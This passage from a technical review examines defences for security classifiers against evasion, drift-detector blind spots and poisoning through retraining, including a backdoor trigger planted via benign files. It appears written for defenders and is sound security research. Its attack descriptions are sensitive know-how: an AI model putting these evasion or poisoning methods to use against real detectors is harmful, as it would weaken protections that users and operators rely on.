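Researchers had already overestimated defences because the defences change. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine published defences for image classifiers that adjust the image or the model afresh for every prediction, much more often than any retraining schedule. All nine did worse than their published results once the attacks took the adjustment into account. Four made an already robust model easier to attack. One defence had 3.7% accuracy under attack instead of the published 51%, and took 518 times as long to run as the model alone. The best case for adaptation was a defence that raised accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7% and took 176 times as long to run, but ordinary robust models are more accurate under attack.

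One of the nine, SODEF, shows how a weak test can mislead. Its original evaluation included attacks built on the unchanging model underneath and then transferred to the full defence. The attack software returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the underlying model, so most of the supposed attacks were ordinary images. It also stopped pushing an image once it had crossed the boundary. Under this kind of test, SODEF was right on 60.9% of images, compared with 53.9% for the underlying model. When Croce and colleagues pushed every image as far as the limit allowed, SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%, nearly two points below the underlying model's.

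*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested four defences that are closer to retraining. These defences use several models and vary which one answers or replace the models over time. The simulated attacker knew roughly what kind of features the target used, but did not know that the target was changing. In one attack, the attacker trained four different surrogates on the target's answers and submitted only altered files that evaded at least three of them. In the other, the attacker repeatedly changed a file and queried the target directly. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded.

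| Data | Surrogates, average | Surrogates, highest | Direct queries, average | Direct queries, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, DREBIN | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| Android, AndroZoo | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Windows, SLEIPNIR | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |

The surrogate averages also include two simpler versions of the attack, and the direct-query averages include a few defences that don't change. The surrogate figures cover only files that had already evaded the surrogates, so they would be lower as a share of all malware. The Windows attacks could only add features, while the Android ones could also remove some.

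Against three of the four changing defences, a file that got through once got through in all 100 repeated attempts. One of these was Morphence, the forerunner of Morphence-2.0, which replaces its models after a set number of queries. It held surrogate attacks on the Windows data to a success rate of about 1%, but direct-query attacks beat it. The fourth defence, StratDef, deliberately combines models that differ from one another. It did better and stopped nearly all surrogate attacks on the AndroZoo data and about 80% of direct-query attacks on DREBIN. This agrees with the results for Neo, which also builds in differences between versions.

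None of these tests included drift. The replacement models learned from the same data as the originals, so the results are evidence against relying on accidental movement of the decision boundary as a defense, but they provide little evidence about retraining on newer data. Rashid and Such also edited features under rules meant to keep each program working, but did not build the modified programs.

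### What rebuilding costs the attacker

Retraining could still be worthwhile if it makes attacks too expensive, even when a determined attacker can always succeed. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) takes this view of security in general and gives some evidence on costs. In a 2021 contest, entrants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a score for each query. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

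| Place | Queries | Contest day of last entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |

The runner-up made 343 queries and the fourth team made 9,982. The contest rewarded using few queries, but the team that used the fewest was the last to finish. It had two people and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages, while the third-placed entrant worked alone. The fourth team probably automated its queries and put little human effort into them. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The winners also did less than 42 days of work, because they spent some of that time waiting to see how their rivals did.

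Suppose every update completely breaks an attack, an assumption that favors the operator. If the attacker needs b days to rebuild the attack and the operator retrains every r days, the attack works for a fraction (r − b)/r of the time, or never if b is at least r.

| Time to rebuild | Retraining every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 day | 97% | 86% | 0% |
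| 2 hours | over 99% | 99% | 92% |

An attacker's second attack should be quicker than the first, so weekly retraining may not be enough, though it would be if every attack took as long as the third-placed entrant's first one. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is engineering a tool that can produce varied attacks that share no obvious marks. Retraining makes the attacker run the tool again, which costs much less than building it. AI systems that write code have probably made such tools cheaper to build since 2021.

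Withholding feedback may do more than retraining to make attacks hard to rebuild. At Facebook, an attacker trying to post spam has to get past checks for automated activity, illegitimate access and unusual behaviour before a classifier judges the content. The first of these checks also tries to stop automated querying. A blocked attacker typically can't tell which check blocked them, and the same post may produce different responses at different times. The attacker may not know that an update has happened, let alone what to change.

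The paper examines a commercial phishing detector that marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. The researchers went through about half of these and stopped when they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name, blurring its logo and cropping images. None of these requires gradients or knowledge of the model's weights. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group as finding no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients.

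This evidence is incomplete because the sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can be certain from a page alone how its author made it. Nasr and colleagues suggest that an attacker without gradients could still search methodically by trying random changes to a file and keeping the best ones, much as their own attack did with gradients.

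Even so, most attackers probably use simple methods, which helps the case for retraining less than it first appears. A small shift in the boundary is most likely to break attacks fitted closely to one version's weights, as in elShehaby and Matrawy's daily-retraining experiment. A blurred logo, by contrast, makes the company's name hard to read, and a new version with slightly different weights will have the same difficulty. The operator has to train the classifier on blurred logos or add a feature that doesn't depend on reading them. Phishers have used tricks against text recognition for decades, and some still worked on the commercial detector in 2022.

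## Attacks on the updating process

The attackers described so far had to evade whichever version of the classifier was in service. Premise 6 of the argument for retraining concerns attackers who interfere with the updates. To update a classifier, an operator needs new training data and, if drift triggers retraining, a signal that the data has changed. An attacker can suppress the signal to keep an outdated version in service, or plant training data to influence what the next version learns.

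### Drift that two windows miss

Many drift detectors compare a recent window of data with an earlier one and raise an alarm if the two differ. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out exactly which changes this comparison misses.

Suppose each window covers four days, and the recent window starts when the earlier one ends. A thief transfers stolen files every fourth day, which raises the share of large uploads on those days from 2% to 10%.

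| Days compared | Earlier window | Recent window | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 4 and 4 |
| 2–5 and 6–9 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 2, 2, 2, 10 | 4 and 4 |
| 3–6 and 7–10 | 2, 2, 10, 2 | 2, 2, 10, 2 | 4 and 4 |

The detector can detect the thefts only when they begin, while the recent window includes a theft and the earlier one doesn't. If nobody acts on that alarm, the signal disappears once both windows contain the pattern. Each window then holds one day of theft and three ordinary days, so the two match however sensitive the test is.

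For the general result, suppose the data at time t is a mixture of two distributions, with a share f(t) from the first. The detector misses the drift if the average of f is the same in both windows for every pair it compares. For two adjacent sliding windows of length *l*, this means

f(t) = f(t + *l*),

so the pattern repeats once per window length. A fixed reference window also misses a repeating pattern if its own average happens to match. A reference window that grows to include all past data is much harder to fool. It misses only changes within its initial period, and only if the later data then stays constant at that period's average.

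Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with a recent window of 100. On a stream that repeated every 100 samples, the sliding-window detector's lowest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.39 in most of the 500 runs, when it should have been near zero. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples also missed the drift, but one with a reference window of 150 found it.

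Running several detectors with different window lengths therefore helps, because drift goes undetected only if all of them miss it. The choice of lengths matters, since four-day and eight-day windows both miss a four-day cycle. With four-day and five-day windows, at least one will detect any repeating pattern in daily totals.

The blind spot can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network using pressure readings that follow daily and weekly cycles. Day-long windows raised alarms at weekends, while week-long windows mainly detected the leak. The operator of an intrusion detector could also use week-long windows to avoid alarms about the weekly routine, but they would hide a theft that happens every week.

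Some other detectors test each feature separately, so they miss changes in how features combine. For example, if long flows used to be large and short ones small, and this reverses, the distribution of durations and the distribution of sizes can both stay the same. Detectors that look for any change within a single window avoid the repeating-pattern problem.

None of these tests included an attacker. A real attacker would have to know the window length and keep to the schedule. Hinder and colleagues also note that such hidden drifts may be numerically unstable.

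### Attacks that also limit the drift signal

An attacker could instead make each altered file look less unusual. Acharya and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, using a neural network that detected Windows malware with over 95% accuracy. Their white-box attack tried to get each malicious file labelled benign, and some versions also penalized visible changes. One penalty kept the altered features close to the originals, another preserved the proportions between a file's features, and the third kept the altered files similar to the originals as a group.

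They measured drift by comparing the network's scores for the malware before and after the changes. One measure, the population stability index or PSI, sorts the scores into bins and adds up

PSI = Σ (c − r) × ln(c/r),

where r is the share of unaltered files in a bin and c is the share of altered ones. If two bins go from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the PSI is 0.08. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as negligible.

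With changes of at most 0.0005 standard deviations per feature, the first two penalties reduced the drift signal, but the network missed only about 3% of the altered files. Even this figure may overstate the attack's effect, because it includes any files that the network would have missed unaltered, and a network with this accuracy could easily miss 3% of malware without an attack.

Larger changes worked much better and caused more drift.

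| Penalty | Largest change per feature | Files labelled benign | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |
| Feature proportions | 0.1 | 52.7% | 0.378 |
| Closeness to the original | 0.1 | 3.1% | 0.076 |
| Similarity as a group | 0.1 | 58.5% | 0.299 |
| Similarity as a group | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |

Acharya and Zhang describe the group penalty as the most detectable, which was true only for tiny changes. For larger changes, it gave the best trade-off in the table between success rate and drift. At 0.2, it got more files through, with less drift, than the attack without a penalty did at 0.1. But no version combined a high success rate with a negligible PSI.

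The comparison used only malware, which makes the result less reassuring. Benign inputs dilute the signal, as with the score monitor that Leong tested. If malware makes up 1% of files, a gap of 0.7 in the malware's scores shrinks to 0.007 across all files, which a monitor could hardly tell from chance. An attacker whose files are rare may therefore not need a penalty.

The attack also had an unrealistic advantage, since it could raise or lower all 2,381 features. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) used the same collection of Windows files and treated only 17 of those features as safe to change without breaking the program.

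### Beating a classifier and a drift detector together

In Yang and colleagues' scenario, a classifier labels each month's files and a drift detector ranks them by how unusual they are. An analyst inspects the top 500, about 8% of a month's Windows files or 12% of its Android files. The attacker succeeds only if the classifier labels a malicious file benign and the file is not in the top 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data, trains surrogate models on it, and builds one set of changes for every file. The changes can raise feature values but not lower them.

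Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On Windows files, the share labelled benign rose from 77.7% to 100% as the limit on each change went from a quarter of a feature's range to the full range. With the drift detector CADE added, making large changes even larger could reduce the share that evaded both the classifier and the detector.

CADE, a drift detector, compresses each file into a short list of numbers and measures how far these are from the average for each class. A very large change moves a file across the classifier's boundary and beyond all the benign training data, so CADE ranks it as unusual. Pushing an input well past the boundary, as advised earlier for surviving an update, can therefore expose the attack.

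Large changes built on a surrogate classifier, however, often evaded the other detector, Transcendent. It assesses a file by its distance from a decision boundary, so a file far out on the benign side can look like a typical benign file. An operator who wants a drift detector to catch evasion should probably choose one that measures something other than the classifier's confidence, as Predict-Detect does with a hidden second model that uses different features.

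### Poisoning through retraining

An attacker who can't alter the operator's stored data may still be able to add to it. Antivirus companies collect files from public platforms where anyone can upload files. If the operator retrains on recent uploads, some of the attacker's files may enter the training set.

Poisoning works with correct labels as well as wrong ones. Yang and colleagues assumed that an analyst labels every new training file correctly. Their attacker plants harmless files that carry a trigger and later adds the trigger to malware, using a backdoor like the one in the noise-based separation study.

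The table gives the share of altered malware that the classifier labelled benign, with and without poisoning. The trigger can also work as an evasion attack without poisoning, so comparing the two sets of results shows what the planted files added. The training data for the poisoned versions included 1,000 planted Windows files or 4,000 planted Android files, roughly 3% and 5% of the total. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

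| Files and size of change | Attacker's surrogate | No poisoning | After poisoned retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, quarter of range | Classifier | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, quarter of range | Small autoencoder | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Windows, full range | Classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Windows, full range | Small autoencoder | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Android, 50 features | Classifier | 72.1% | 87.8% |
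| Android, 50 features | Small autoencoder | 72.2% | 87.3% |
| Android, 500 features | Small autoencoder | 95.4% | 99.7% |

Poisoning clearly made evasion easier on the Android files, especially when the attacker could change only 50 features. On the Windows files the effect was mixed, partly because evasion already worked so well that poisoning could improve it only slightly. Retraining on planted data can therefore leave a classifier easier to evade than before, but an attacker may have no reason to plant the data if evasion already works well.

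Planting more files sometimes lowered the attack's combined success against both CADE and the autoencoder-based version of Transcendent. Yang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder has to distinguish the planted files to reconstruct them, and because space near the benign average is limited, it moves them outwards. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, going from 100 to 1,000 planted files increased the altered malware's average distance from the benign centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder the distance barely changed, so the effect is not a dependable defence.

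The design favoured the attacker in one respect, because every file added at retraining was planted. In practice, files from other sources would dilute the planted ones.

### How the attacker's share limits the damage

The effect of that dilution is easiest to calculate for a very simple detector. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied one that flags any input further than a radius r from a centre, which is the mean of its training data. The detector updates the centre after every input it accepts. To get a malicious input from outside the radius accepted, an attacker sends acceptable inputs at the edge nearest to it, which pull the centre towards it.

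Suppose first that the attacker sends all the data. If the detector averages over a window of n inputs, each planted input moves the centre by r/n, so *i* of them move it by *i*/n radii. If it remembers everything, new inputs count for less and less, and the centre moves by at most

ln(1 + *i*/n).

With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 3,000 inputs to move the centre three radii if the detector uses a fixed window, and about 19,000 if it has unlimited memory. But a detector with unlimited memory adapts just as slowly to changes in honest users' behaviour, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

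Kloft and Laskov tested the fixed-window version on recorded web requests, using a 250-request window and real exploits as the attacks. An attacker with full control of the new data never had to replace more than 35% of the window, or about 88 requests.

The result is much better for the operator if the attacker controls only a share ν of the data. Let D be how far the centre has moved, in radii. On average, each new input pushes the centre outwards by ν/n, while honest inputs pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance at

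D = ν / (1 − ν).

| Attacker's share of the data | Furthest average movement, in radii |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 33% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 |

To get a malicious input 1.2 radii from the centre accepted, an attacker has to move the centre 0.2 radii, which requires supplying about 17% of the data. An attacker who supplies 5% will on average never move it that far, however long the attack lasts. A longer window slows the centre's movement but doesn't reduce how far it can eventually move.

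One important condition for the limit is that the average of the honest traffic stays fixed. If that average drifts by 0.15 radii in the attacker's direction, the limit becomes 0.15 + ν/(1 − ν), and a 5% share is then enough to reach 0.2. An attacker who waits for such drift therefore needs much less data.

The other condition is that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs. As the centre moves, some honest inputs fall outside the radius. The detector no longer learns from them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attacker makes faster progress. Kloft and Laskov therefore cap the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the cap, the operator restores a safe earlier state and pauses updates. With a cap of 1% and an attacker's share of 5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii.

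An attacker's influence depends on their share of the training data, which can be much larger than their share of the traffic. Suppose an attacker plants 20 files among a day's 10,000, and the operator retrains on the 100 most unusual. If those 100 include all 20 planted files, the attacker's share rises from 0.2% to 20%. In the simple detector, this would raise the limit from 0.002 to 0.25 radii. Selecting drifted samples saves labelling effort but gives more influence to an attacker who can produce unusual files.

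### Telling valid drift from poisoned drift

An attacker may also want to cause false drift signals. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe how planted data can make a classifier adapt to a change that hasn't happened, slow its adaptation to one that has, or use up the labelling budget. The budget is lost even if the expert recognises every planted example, because checking them takes time.

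They distinguish attacks that add isolated bad examples from attacks that add a coherent group of them, which looks more like a real change. Their drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reproduce the recent data, including its labels. It tracks how the reproduction error changes from batch to batch and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the later one. Two additions are meant to keep bad examples from distorting the detector. One limits how much examples with extreme errors can change the network's weights. The other models noise and switches off parts of the input that seem corrupted.

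Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five established ones on 12 data streams, six of them artificial. They simulated isolated attacks by giving 5% to 25% of examples a random wrong label, and coherent attacks by inserting 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples. Their detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, even when only a small part of the data had labels. Limiting extreme examples helped more against isolated attacks, and the noise model helped more against coherent ones.

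They report that with the most inserted groups, 100, the older detectors led to results worse than random guessing. Those groups contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of streams that range from one million to 9.6 million examples, so the planted examples alone can hardly explain so much damage. More likely, false alarms led the system to discard a well-trained classifier and start again from a small batch of recent data, some of it planted.

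The tests show that some detectors tolerate bad data better than others, but not that they can tell an attack from natural drift. Random wrong labels are closer to ordinary labelling errors than to a planned attack, and the artificial groups were not designed to fool this detector. The tests did not include correctly labelled poison, like the kind Yang and colleagues used. An attacker who slowly adds data that natural drift could also produce would give any such detector little evidence of an attack.

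### When a classifier learns its own mistakes

Self-training lets an attacker influence the labels without editing them, because every malicious input that gets past the classifier enters the next training set labeled as benign.

Suppose a detector gives each flow a suspicion score and raises an alert above a threshold. At each weekly update, it sets the threshold halfway between the average score of the flows it labelled benign that week and the average of those it labelled malicious. The threshold starts at 60. Each week the detector sees three benign flows, with scores of 10, 20 and 30, and five malicious ones, with scores of 50, 50, 50, 62 and 120.

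In the first week the detector catches the flows at 62 and 120 and labels the three at 50 benign. The benign average is then 35 and the malicious average is 91, so the new threshold is 63. The next week the detector misses the flow at 62 as well.

| Version | Threshold | Malicious flows caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 2 of 5 |
| After one update on its own labels | 63 | 1 of 5 |
| After two updates on its own labels | 79 | 1 of 5 |
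| After one update on true labels | 43 | 5 of 5 |

The original detector would have caught a flow with a score of 75, but after two updates the detector lets it through. By sending flows that barely pass, an attacker can cause the updated detector to accept more obvious ones.

A little outside information can stop the threshold from rising further. If an analyst corrects the label of one of the flows at 50 every week, the threshold stays at about 55 after the first update, and the detector still catches the flow at 62. The most useful labels in this example are for flows that the detector accepted, which an analyst who reviews only alerts would never see.

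The success of self-training in JailbreaksOverTime doesn't contradict this, because its detector started with a month of true labels and nobody was trying to mislead it. The simple detector that Kloft and Laskov studied has the same weakness, since it learns only from inputs it has already accepted.

### Speed against vetting

Problems with a training sample often emerge only later, for instance when another company identifies the file or a customer reports a break-in. Short retraining intervals leave less time to find these problems before the sample enters training. The operator can reduce the risk by holding new data for a few days before training on it. The table gives the chance that a planted sample enters training before anybody recognises it, assuming that it arrives at a random point between updates and that recognition takes five days.

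| Retraining interval | No hold | Two-day hold | Five-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17% | 10% | 0% |
| 7 days | 71% | 43% | 0% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A five-day hold removes the risk at every interval, and it also defeats an attacker who knows the schedule and plants samples just before an update. The hold delays learning, but a new sample waits only five and a half days on average with daily retraining and a five-day hold, compared with 15 days with monthly retraining and no hold. An operator who retrains monthly can therefore usually learn faster and vet samples more safely by switching to daily retraining with a hold. Speed and vetting conflict only when the operator wants to learn from data within a few days.

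Whether a hold is acceptable depends on the attack. In JailbreaksOverTime, waiting two months between updates on true labels made little difference, so a week's hold would have had almost no effect. But retraining after even a one-day hold is useless against a phishing campaign that ends in 20 hours.

Other defences add less delay, but each has its own gap. The delays below are rough estimates, not measurements.

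| Defence | Delay | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the share of data from one source | None | Poison spread over many accounts |
| Training that limits extreme examples | None | Poison that resembles natural drift |
| Test on old attacks before release | Minutes to hours | A backdoor whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Analyst checks each label | Hours to days | Poison with correct labels |
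| Hold on new data | As long as the hold | Poison that nobody recognises in time |

Testing each version against old attacks takes little effort and can catch negative flips and some of the damage from poisoning. It is weak against backdoors, because a poisoned version behaves normally until the trigger appears. Label checks take the most time and can't stop backdoors either, but they do prevent the slide in the self-training example.

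The backdoor that Yang and colleagues tested relies on files that are truly benign, so an operator could hold new benign files for a week before training on them, but train on confirmed attacks immediately. This would slow the main route for that kind of poisoning while keeping the response to new attacks fast. It carries a smaller risk, because an attacker could submit malware made to resemble a popular program and so cause false alarms.

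Pausing updates can also help an attacker. Kloft and Laskov count an attack as failed once the false positive cap restores a safe state and stops the updates. But an attacker who can already evade the restored version could send junk to push up the false positive rate, which would bring that version back and keep it in service until somebody turns the updates on again.
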